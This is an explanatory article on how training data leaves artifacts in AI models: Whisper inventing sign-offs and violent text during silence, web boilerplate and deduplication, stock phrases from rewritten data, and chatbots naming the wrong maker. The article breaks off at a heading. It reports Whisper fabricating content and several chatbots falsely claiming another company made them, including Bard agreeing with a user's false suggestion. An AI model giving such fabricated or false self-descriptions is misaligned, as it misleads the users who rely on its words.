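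They judged 38% of these transcripts to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated broadcasters, thanked viewers or gave web addresses. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a confused passage that mentions a "terror knife" and says he killed a number of people.

The knife is an invented fact, since that passage is very unlikely to have appeared in any training transcript. The "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added to a retelling of Cinderella is an artifact. Some cases are both, such as a request to visit "SnowBibbleDog.com", which follows the familiar form of a sign-off but gives an address that looks made up.

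The study probably undercounts learned sign-offs. Koenecke and colleagues looked for invented text by transcribing each segment twice and checking by hand the transcripts that differed. A stock phrase is more likely than a random story to come out the same both times, in which case this method would miss it.

Pauses may also have contributed. Speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of the recording time on average, compared with 15% for the others. Segments with a larger share of silence were somewhat more likely to produce inventions, but the difference was small (29% silence in segments with inventions and 26% in those without).

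These rates are now largely out of date. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text on only 12 of the 187 segments where it had done so before. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions on those segments from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the competitors because the segments were chosen for Whisper's failures, and other models may fail on different segments.

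The sign-offs have been linked to news reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. Those reports describe how OpenAI used Whisper after training it, so the sign-offs are better evidence that Whisper's own training data included online video.

### Skipping silence and blocking phrases

The simplest remedy is to remove the parts of a recording without speech before giving it to Whisper. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which Whisper large-v3 failed, either by repeating itself or by writing words when a speech detector found no voice. The search flagged 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, a collection of sounds from YouTube, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the spoken parts. The collections differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that carefully removing the parts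 without speech prevents most failures.

Automatic cutting is less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite a result of 61% for Silero, a widely used speech detector, on a collection of everyday sounds. If Silero lets through 39% of noise clips and Whisper produces text for nearly all of them, about 39% of the noise clips still end up with text. A stricter setting would let less noise through but also discard more quiet speech.

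A blocklist instead deletes known phrases from the finished transcript. On 4,421 clips in which the detector found no voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's merged list, so the list would miss almost half of the invented text. On clips with speech, roughly a fifth of the outputs also matched, and some of those phrases were probably spoken. A blocklist would delete, for example, a "thank you" that someone did say at the end of a meeting. It works best when applied only to passages where a speech detector has found no speech.

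Whisper's built-in thresholds help only if the software running the model applies them. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, which many companies use to run models at scale, has no settings for them. A separate speech detector or blocklist would still work with vLLM, but users would have to add it themselves.

### Retraining the decoder

Wang and colleagues tried to correct the model itself by switching off some of its decoder's self-attention heads, units that combine information from different positions in the text so far. They switched off the same-numbered heads, out of 20 per layer, in all 32 layers of Whisper's decoder and measured how often the model still produced text when given city noise. Without heads 1, 6 and 11, the rate fell from 99.97% to 24.1%, but the word error rate on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.12% to 3.57%.

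They then turned the heads back on and fine-tuned only those heads, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.51% of the noise clips and had a word error rate of 2.19% on speech. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder on the same recordings, the model produced text for only 0.01% of the noise clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%, apparently because it had learned to output nothing.

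Calling these "three crazy heads" is a little misleading. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no special relation to head 1 in the next, and the three numbers cover 96 of the decoder's 640 heads. Wang and colleagues also chose the heads and the length of training with the same noise clips they used for the final score, so the rate may be higher on other noise. They tested speech only on English audiobooks, which would not reveal whether the model had begun to miss speech in other languages or short remarks.

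Training a speech model on non-speech audio can make it invent fewer words, but it can also make the model miss those words when they are spoken. Zolkepli found this with a Malay version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words on 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the model it started from. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases from a list of those that speech models invent, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original model. Specialization in Malay may explain part of the loss, since the phrases came from 83 languages.

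Zolkepli's remedy was to teach the model to transcribe the phrases that Whisper tends to invent when someone says them, and to leave them out otherwise. A speech generator read out such phrases, which gave 22,845 training clips with correct transcripts. Since the same words now appeared in both kinds of example, the model had to rely on the sound to decide. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each time with and without these clips. Most versions used adapters like those in AnimateDiff. The table shows the version that Zolkepli considered best, along with its counterpart.

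| Model | Words on clips without voices | Spoken phrases recovered | Word errors, English | Character errors, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

On room tone, the version with spoken phrases wrote words on one of the 42 clips, compared with 26 for the original. Adding the phrases improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs. It also reduced words on clips without voices in 31 pairs, though not in the pair shown in the table. However, as the last column shows, every fine-tuned version was worse than the original across the 58 languages, which a test in English alone would not have revealed.

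The 99.9% in the first row is partly a result of how Zolkepli chose the clips, since many were included because large-v3 had produced words for them. Almost any change to the model would lower that figure. The comparison between the two fine-tuned versions is fairer, but adding the spoken phrases also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. Adding the same amount of ordinary speech might have helped as well, but Zolkepli did not test this. The improved recovery may also reflect training on synthetic voices, because the test phrases came from speech generators too.

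Another approach leaves the weights alone and adjusts the encoder's features while the model runs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a simple linear rule could separate sounds that led the model to invent text from sounds that did not. Using this to shift the features reduced the rate of invented text from large-v3 on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The encoder's output therefore contains much of the information needed to avoid inventing text, but the decoder uses it poorly.

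### Newer speech recognizers

Recent recognizers still write text when nobody speaks. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper model, tested several of them on noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to account for uncertainty in the signal, did so for 4.5%. These rates are lower than Whisper's, but they come from different recordings, so they do not show how much the field has improved. They also do not separate credits from other invented text.

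At least some models other than Whisper have learned the sign-offs. *HalluAudio* (2026), a set of tests for models that answer questions about sound, includes eleven models' answers about a recording with no intelligible speech. MiMo-Audio answered that the speaker says "Thank you for watching!", and Phi-4-Multimodal's answer included "and subscribe for more videos!". Only Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly described white noise. This is only one recording, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the wording of the sign-offs strongly suggests that the models that produced them learned from online video or from transcripts of it.

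Those transcripts may have come from Whisper itself. Developers often run Whisper on large collections of speech and train new models on the transcripts. NVIDIA built Granary, a speech collection in 25 European languages, partly this way and trained its Canary and Parakeet recognizers on it. Zolkepli argues that filtering out Whisper's invented text first, as NVIDIA does, leaves the new model without examples of how to handle silence, so it inherits the fault anyway.

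That is plausible but untested, because Zolkepli measured only versions of Whisper. Clean transcripts give a model little basis for connecting silence with a credit, though it may still output other text during silence. NVIDIA also added non-speech audio to Canary's training data. Wang and colleagues mention that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, was less prone than the original to inventing text on long recordings.

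### Adverts and music in generated speech

Speech generators, which turn text into sound, can reproduce what surrounds speech in recordings. OpenAI wrote in its release notes of June 7, 2025, as reproduced by Devicebase (2025), that ChatGPT's voice mode still occasionally produced "unintended sounds resembling ads, gibberish, or background music". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's voice is now more natural and can consistently translate conversations* mentions a user who heard an advertisement during a conversation, although OpenAI did not serve ads at the time.

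OpenAI gave neither a rate nor a cause in these notes. Podcasts and radio programs would be an obvious source, since they often cut straight from conversation to an advert or music. A model that learned to continue such recordings could do the same.

Microsoft trained VibeVoice, a model that generates conversations of up to 90 minutes, on podcasts. Its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, says that background music appears spontaneously and that users cannot directly control it. Music is more likely if the sample of the voice to be imitated has music behind it, but introductory words such as "Welcome to" or "Hello" can trigger it even with a clean sample. Podcasts often play music under the introduction, so such words make music more probable. The phrase "news photo" had the same kind of effect in Stable Diffusion.

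The documentation also says that the training data contained no music. This presumably means no separate music recordings, because it also says the developers deliberately left background sounds in the speech recordings. They liked it when music came in at the right moment and called it "a little easter egg". The developers therefore hardly saw the music as an artifact, though it is one for someone who uses the model to read out bus announcements. The documentation gives no figures for how often the music appears, but it describes the larger version of the model as less likely to add it unexpectedly.

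## Web page boilerplate in language models

Web pages surround their content with boilerplate, material that recurs on many pages and that model developers don't want. A news article, for example, comes with a menu above it, adverts and "share this" buttons between its paragraphs, and a cookie notice and copyright line below. A language model that trains on whole pages learns the boilerplate along with the articles.

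### From a web page to training text

Web pages are written in HTML, code that mixes text with layout instructions. Common Crawl stores this code and also publishes a text-only version that keeps most of the words. C4, an early public training set with about 750 gigabytes of English text, was built from that version. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, describes most of this raw text as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicates.

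Many later developers went back to the HTML and used an extractor, a program that tries to keep only a page's main content. jusText, an older extractor, splits a page into blocks and judges each by its length and its share of links and of common words like "the". It drops most menus because they are short blocks full of links. Trafilatura and Resiliparse, which developers now use more often, also follow hand-written rules.

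*DataComp-LM* (2024) compared the output of these tools on about 900,000 pages. The text-only version averaged 2,824 tokens per page, while Resiliparse's output averaged 1,329 and Trafilatura's 1,179. Many of the extra lines were navigation bars, notices and copyright statements, so boilerplate may make up about half of the text on an average page.

Removing boilerplate from training data helps. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens of either the text-only version or Trafilatura's output. Those trained on Trafilatura's output did clearly better on standard tests. The result was the basis for FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens.

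Some boilerplate gets past the extractor. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes another training set, whose developers still found menu items and social media counters in Trafilatura's output. They added rules for single lines, deleting any that consisted of one word, a number or a counter such as "3 likes". They also cut "sign-in" from the beginning of short lines, "Read more..." from the end and "items in cart" from anywhere in the line. They discarded a page if the flagged lines held more than 5% of its words.

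Rules like these have to be rewritten for every language. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that "read more", "edit source" and "view map" were still among the most frequent phrases in HPLT v2, a cleaned multilingual collection.

### Boilerplate in the output of early models

OpenAI trained its 2019 language model, GPT-2, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. GPT-2 still learned boilerplate, though this selection should have kept out the worst spam. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes an attempt to recover training text from the model. In one set of 200,000 samples, several hundred repeated the user guidelines of a single website.

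The researchers then picked 1,800 samples that looked like copies, and OpenAI's staff checked them against the training data. Of these, 604 reproduced training text, including 54 licences, terms of use or copyright notices, 45 promotional texts and 11 web forms. These counts show what kinds of text GPT-2 had memorized, but not how often an ordinary user would have seen them, because the researchers had looked for likely copies.

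Pieces of a page's code can also turn up in the middle of generated text. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) reports HTML fragments in some of the 56,700 news articles that nine models wrote for the study, mostly in those from the smaller models. The faulty articles were regenerated, and the paper doesn't say how many there were.

Boilerplate can be both an artifact of the training data and memorized text. A legal notice that appears word for word on thousands of pages is a feature those pages share, like the logo on stock photos, but it is also a specific text that a model can memorize. Measurements of copied text therefore provide some evidence about boilerplate too.

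### Finding repeated text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched C4 and three other datasets for repeated text. One 61-word passage, which promises wedding ideas that will "make the people around you amazed", occurred 61,036 times in C4.

C4's developers had already tried to remove repeated text. According to Penedo and colleagues, the developers compared windows of three lines and counted two windows as a match only if they were identical. The wedding passage begins mid-sentence, so it probably survived because each page had different words in front of it.

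Lee and colleagues used two methods. The first finds exact copies of at least 50 tokens, wherever they occur in a document. A program joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Passages that begin alike end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do, so the program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbors in the list. It then deletes the extra copies and leaves the rest of each document in place.

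This method can miss pages that a program has filled in from a template. Two flight adverts may use almost the same sentences but name different airports, months and countries every few words. The second method therefore compares whole documents. It treats each document as a set of five-word sequences and measures the overlap s, the number of sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either.

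Comparing every pair among 365 million documents would take far too long, so the program uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that looks random, and the program records the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s. The program repeats this with 9,000 hash functions, sorts the results into 450 groups of 20, and compares two documents more closely only if all 20 numbers in at least one group match. The chance of this is

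1 − (1 − s^20)^450

If two documents overlap by 80%, the program has a 99.5% chance of flagging them as possible duplicates. The chance falls to 30% at 70% overlap and to less than 2% at 60%. The program then checks the flagged pairs further and keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 documents.

Exact matching removed 7.2% of C4's tokens, and near-duplicate matching removed 3% of its documents. Neither method removes short boilerplate such as "Read more" from pages that otherwise differ. A shorter minimum length for exact matches would remove more of it, but about 90% of tokens belong to a repeated sequence of ten tokens, so a ten-token minimum would delete most ordinary English.

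### Copied output before and after deduplication

Lee and colleagues then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token sequence that also occurred in the training data. They also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. The table shows the share of copied tokens after one pass through the data.

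| Training data | No prompt | Prompt from repeated text | Prompt from unique text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 35.88% | 0.42% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 3.34% | 0.42% |
| Exact copies removed | 0.14% | 5.71% | 0.22% |

Deduplication made copying without a prompt ten to fourteen times rarer. Removing near-duplicates made no difference for prompts from unique documents, as one would expect if repetition causes most of the copying. The deduplicated models predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

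Most of the copied passages in Lee and colleagues' examples are advertising. One, from a contractor's website, includes a phone number and occurs 5,497 times in C4. Another, a description of holiday lodges, occurs 571 times. The wedding passage can account for almost none of the 1.93%, despite its 61,036 copies, because it appears in only about one document in 6,000. A model that matched the training distribution would write it about 17 times in 100,000 texts.

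At least 7% of C4's tokens belonged to repeated passages, so an ideal model would produce such passages at a similar rate. It would therefore have copied more overall than the real model did.

Deduplication can also remove text that developers might want to keep. Lee and colleagues warn that attributions often recur across documents, so deleting repeated passages may remove the credit but leave the content. Even without deduplication, a model may reproduce content without its credit. GPT-2 reproduced long stretches of computer code, but the researchers who extracted it could almost never recover the authors' notices, which were often in a separate file.

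### Why ten copies count for more than ten

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, compared how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data with how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generated it. On average, the models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one.

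An ideal model would produce it ten times as often. If the output grows as a power of the number of copies d, the exponent is

log 1000 / log 10 = 3

so the output is roughly proportional to d³. Each of the ten copies then contributes 100 times as much as a single copy would. Doubling the number of copies multiplies the output by eight, and removing nine copies out of ten reduces it to a thousandth.

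The models produced repeated sequences less often than an ideal model would, so they did not repeat common text more often than the data did. The shortfall was largest for sequences with few copies. A small model cannot store everything, and it retains little of a passage that it is trained on only once. An imperfect filter can therefore be more useful than the mixture formula suggests, at least for long passages with few copies. Short phrases such as "Read more" are so common and easy to learn that their frequency in the output is probably much closer to their frequency in the data.

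Kandpal and colleagues also generated a million texts from each of two models trained by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on C4 with exact copies removed reproduced about one-twentieth as many distinct training passages as the model trained on the original C4.

Repetition can also harm what a model learns from the rest of its data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% were a small sample repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only about as well on new text as a model half its size.

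The damage was smaller with far fewer or far more repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in between, the model can just about memorize the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity. A tiny sample takes little capacity to memorize, and the model does not see a large one often enough to memorize it.

Repeated training data did the most harm to models' ability to copy from the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues tested this ability with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a good model should predict better with each repetition. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repetitions, some models did as badly on this test as normal models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the harm was equivalent to reducing the model's size by at most about 15%.

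### The limits of deduplication

These three studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and later work has qualified their advice. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) retested Lee and colleagues' models. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing exact copies lowered the share that the model had memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies. The suggested reason is that no method finds every copy in hundreds of gigabytes of text. For example, a program that removes 99% of 20,000 copies leaves 200.

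Repeating a whole dataset also seems less harmful than repeating a small part of it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on 100 million tokens from C4 and found that 59 passes through the data gave the best result, whether or not the data had been deduplicated further.

Too much deduplication can increase the share of advertising in the training data. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web every month or two, and many pages appear in dozens of them. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots but hardly improved the models they trained.

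To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text the program had kept and another on the text it had deleted, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept text had more adverts, more incoherent lists of keywords and worse formatting, probably because good pages stay online for years and match their own later copies, while spam pages disappear sooner. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave better models.

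### The cost of crude rules

C4's developers used simple rules to remove boilerplate and other unwanted text. They deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which removed most menu items and buttons but also headings, lists and many lines of poetry. They also deleted lines that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy, and discarded any page with a curly bracket.

The last rule removes any page that contains even one curly bracket, however long the page is. Curly brackets are common in program code and rare in ordinary prose, so the rule removes pages where scraps of code remain in the text-only version. It also removes programming tutorials, forum answers about software and many pages with mathematical formulas.

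Penedo and colleagues measured how much text such rules remove from one snapshot and designed milder ones.

| Rule | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| C4: delete lines without final punctuation | about 30% |
| C4: delete pages with a curly bracket | 2.8% |
| FineWeb: delete pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| FineWeb: delete pages where at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
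| FineWeb: delete pages where at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.7% |

C4's punctuation rule helped more than its other rules on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. But Penedo and colleagues thought it discarded too much text. Their own three rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score across several tests by about 1%, more than C4's punctuation rule did.

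Keeping the rule about curly brackets gave a small improvement on HellaSwag, but HellaSwag contains no programming tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing code. Developers can add code from sites such as GitHub, but a repository of finished programs is a poor substitute for pages that explain code in prose.

C4's developers also discarded any page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the deleted pages and found that this rule disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

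### Judging single lines with a language model

A language model can classify a line by its meaning instead of its punctuation. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from FineWeb, which had already gone through all the steps above. After some corrections by hand, about 14% of the lines counted as low quality. Promotional text made up 2.2% of all lines, contact details 1.2%, navigation 1.0% and legal notices 0.9%. Together, these four kinds of boilerplate made up about one line in 19. The largest low-quality groups were badly formatted or faulty lines (4.0%) and bibliographic references (2.7%).

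Two people checked 726 of GPT-4o mini's labels and mostly agreed with them. Henriksson and colleagues then trained a smaller classifier on the labels and used it to score every line in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The classifier scores each line by itself, whereas GPT-4o mini was given up to 15 lines at a time. Some lines are harder to classify without the lines around them, because "Contact us for details" may be a button on one page and part of a quoted letter on another.

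Small models with 124 million parameters were trained five times each on the full sample and on two filtered versions, with 8% and 25% of the text removed. The models trained on either filtered version reached the full-sample models' best HellaSwag score in about a third fewer training steps, and their final scores were slightly higher.

The experiment had no control with the same amount of text removed at random, which would show how much the choice of lines matters. The definition of low quality also includes program code and references, so this filter may have a subtler form of the curly-bracket rule's flaw. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that a good language model should recognize a copyright notice or phone number, and they wanted only to make such lines rarer.

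### Choosing an extractor

A better extractor would leave less for filters to remove. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same web pages, applied the same filters to the extracted text and trained models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much text remained after filtering and how well the models did on a general set of tests. For the last column, Li and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training data with pages containing tables and asked the models questions about tables.

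| Extractor | Tokens left | General score | Questions about tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7 |
| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6 |

The extractors' general scores are too close to rank them. When Li and colleagues repeated the training of smaller models three times, scores for the same set-up varied by about as much as scores for different extractors. The scores for tables do differ, because jusText usually deletes tables and Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of their cells. Models trained on jusText's output also scored up to 3.6 points lower on a programming test.

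Extractors with similar average scores can produce very different training data. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. Combining the output of all three extractors gave up to 71% more text, or 58% after another round of deduplication, without lowering the scores.

The difference may be larger at an earlier stage. In *FLUX* (2026), models with 530 million parameters scored 43.3% when trained on Trafilatura's text and 40.9% when trained on Resiliparse's. Trafilatura needed about seven times as much computing time and kept half as many tokens. Li and colleagues applied a strict quality filter after extraction, which may have hidden such a difference by discarding the pages with the most boilerplate.

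*WCXB* (2026) tested extractors on many types of web page and measured how much boilerplate they let through. Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the boilerplate passages and Trafilatura 6.6%, but Resiliparse also found more of the required content (74.5% compared with 69.5%). Goose3 let through only 2.4% of the boilerplate but missed half of the required content.

### Extraction with a small language model

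*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. Its extractor, MinerU-HTML, splits a page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line. It then shortens long blocks and strips most of the layout code so that the page fits into the model's input. The model labels each block "main" or "other", and the extractor joins the original versions of the "main" blocks.

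At each decision, the software blocks every token except those two labels. The model can therefore discard a paragraph by mistake, but it cannot add or change a word.

Running even a small model on all 300 billion pages in Common Crawl would cost too much. But most websites generate their pages from templates, so Ma and colleagues group similar pages from the same site and run the model on one page per group. They turn its decisions into rules that specify, for example, which part of the page holds the article, and apply these rules to the rest of the group, so the model reads only 0.4% of the pages.

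On its developers' own test set, MinerU-HTML preserved code blocks with a similarity of 0.91 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.13. For formulas, MinerU-HTML scored 0.94 and Trafilatura scored 0.61. In the *WCXB* test, which another group designed, MinerU-HTML scored 0.827 overall and Trafilatura scored 0.791. An improved version of Trafilatura, rs-trafilatura, scored 0.859, so a language model is not yet clearly better than good rules at finding the main text.

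Ma and colleagues also trained models on 62 billion tokens from each extractor, filtered and deduplicated in the same way. The average score on 13 tests was 50.82% with MinerU-HTML and 49.74% with Trafilatura. This 1.08-point difference is about as large as the variation Li and colleagues saw between repeated runs on other tests, so the benefit for general ability is less certain than the benefit for code and formulas.

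Question-answering tests reveal little about how often a model writes "Read more" after an article, since a model can answer well and still add this text. Chatbot users seldom see such boilerplate because further training on conversations teaches a model what a reply looks like, and replies rarely end with web page text such as a cookie notice.

### Stock phrases from rewritten text

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes an influential version called WRAP, which paraphrases pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers and mixes the results with the original text. Rewriting can remove boilerplate from the middle of a paragraph, which an extractor that keeps or drops whole blocks cannot do. In examples from *RePro* (2025), a model trained to rewrite pages removed navigation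 text and image placeholders and kept the substance of the page.

Unlike MinerU-HTML, a rewriter chooses its own words, so its habits enter the training data. If a share r of the documents has gone through the rewriter, a phrase appears at the rate

e = (1 − r) × e_web + r × e_rewritten

Suppose a phrase such as "it is important to note" occurs in 0.1% of web pages and in 4% of rewritten ones. If half of the training documents are rewritten, the phrase occurs in 2.05% of all training documents, about 20 times as often as before. The phrase is then an artifact of the cleaning, like the blur that a logo-erasing program left in WebVid's clips.

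The usual filters would not catch the phrase. It is far too short for exact deduplication, and a classifier that looks for low-quality lines would not flag a fluent sentence. The highest-scoring lines in Henriksson and colleagues' sample were ordinary, well-formed sentences of the kind language models produce easily. Text that people copy from chatbots onto their own web pages can introduce the same phrases without any rewriting by developers.

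Published measurements support part of this concern. *Recycling the Web* (2025) counted the different pairs of neighboring words in samples of equal length and found fewer in rewritten text than in good web text, but more than in three other kinds of synthetic text. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared human-written abstracts with paraphrases by a Llama model and found the paraphrases more predictable and more even in sentence length. Paraphrases by LLaDA, a diffusion language model, stayed much closer to the original wording, so the effect depends on which model does the rewriting.

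*RePro*, by contrast, reports no repeated formatting or loss of variety in the many rewritten pages inspected, perhaps because its rewriter was trained to preserve each page's style and structure. *SlopBench* (2026), which tests current models for stock signs of AI writing, found that every model used more varied language than the human texts used for comparison. But it also cites earlier studies that found less variety in newer models than in older ones, or in people's drafts after they had used a writing assistant.

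These results are compatible because a text can use a large vocabulary and still repeat stock phrases, for example by opening every second paragraph the same way. To measure the artifact itself, researchers would have to count particular phrases in a collection of web pages before and after rewriting, and then in the output of models trained on each version.

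## Chatbots that say another company made them

A model that rewrites web pages leaves its stock phrases in the training data, and text from a chatbot can also include the name of the chatbot's maker. On December 8, 2023, security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declining a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". xAI had released Grok widely only that week, as a competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT (Creative Collaboration, *Elon Musk's new AI bot, Grok, causes stir*, 2023).

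The Hindu reports that some users asked whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's code. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer who had worked on Grok, replied that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up with its web data. The Daily Dot quotes more of the reply, in which Babuschkin called the problem very rare, promised to fix it in future versions and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

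The company name in Grok's refusal indicates where the text came from, like the Getty logo on a generated picture. Chatbots tend to refuse requests in a few set phrases, so a model can easily learn a phrase with the company's name in it. Grok also copied the other company's rule, which it gave as its reason for refusing.

### Why models copy "I am" statements

Unlike "Paris is the capital of France," the sentence "OpenAI made me" becomes false when another company's chatbot writes it. The training objective doesn't account for this difference and rewards the model for predicting either sentence.

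A language model can get its maker's name only from its training and the text in front of it. Developers collect most of the training text before they release the model, when few web pages mention the model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. Text from before GPT-4's release contained much more about GPT-3.

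As with Whisper's credits, a model tends to produce the line that was most common in its training data for that context. Few passages in the training data show a chatbot naming a new company as its maker. If 60% of the passages where a chatbot names its maker name OpenAI, a new company's model that matches its training data perfectly will name OpenAI 60% of the time, or every time if the software always picks the most likely answer.

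Only each company's share of the passages matters here. Sixty passages out of a hundred lead to the same answer as 600,000 out of a million, although a real model might learn little from a hundred. Filtering out 99% of these passages, regardless of which company they name, therefore doesn't change the answer. Filtering works better against watermarks because a picture doesn't need a logo, whereas an answer to "Who made you?" nearly always includes a name.

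A chatbot's answer about who made it also depends on the language of the question. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Wenxin was probably more prominent in Chinese text about chatbots than in English text. When a user suggested in Chinese that Baidu had developed Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, Bard agreed, and it gave the same answer after the user switched to English. Its first answer was by then part of the text from which it predicted the next one.

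### How the names get into the data

Babuschkin described how developers can accidentally train a model on ChatGPT's answers, which people post online and developers collect along with the rest of the web. Developers can also train on another model's answers deliberately, through distillation. They have a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and train a "student" model on the answers. Distillation also produced the fast versions of LTX-2.3.

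Reuters found many examples of US AI models being used to train Chinese ones in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Solutions to difficult problems seldom mention who wrote them, so a model trained on a dataset like this may gain skills without learning to say that OpenAI made it. Ordinary conversations are more likely to include the name of the original model or its developer.

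Some developers may also buy conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Chinese developers bought transcripts of conversations with American models from resellers, who had often saved them without the users' consent. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is a party to this dispute.

The same company may use both routes. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites Musk's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI models. Babuschkin's explanation may still be correct for the first Grok, since xAI could have started distilling later.

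### DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT

The best-known case came a year after Grok's, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed very well on standard tests. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in TechCrunch's tests. When someone asked how to use DeepSeek's programming interface, V3 gave instructions for OpenAI's.

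On December 27 the researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* reports that five answers named ChatGPT and three named DeepSeek V3. Eight answers are too few to estimate reliably how often V3 names ChatGPT, and the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 91%. But the mix of answers suggests that V3 had learned its own name without learning to use it consistently.

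An earlier Chinese chatbot, iFlytek's Spark, seemed to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to an OpenAI page for programmers. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed training datasets that many companies use.

### How common mistaken identity is

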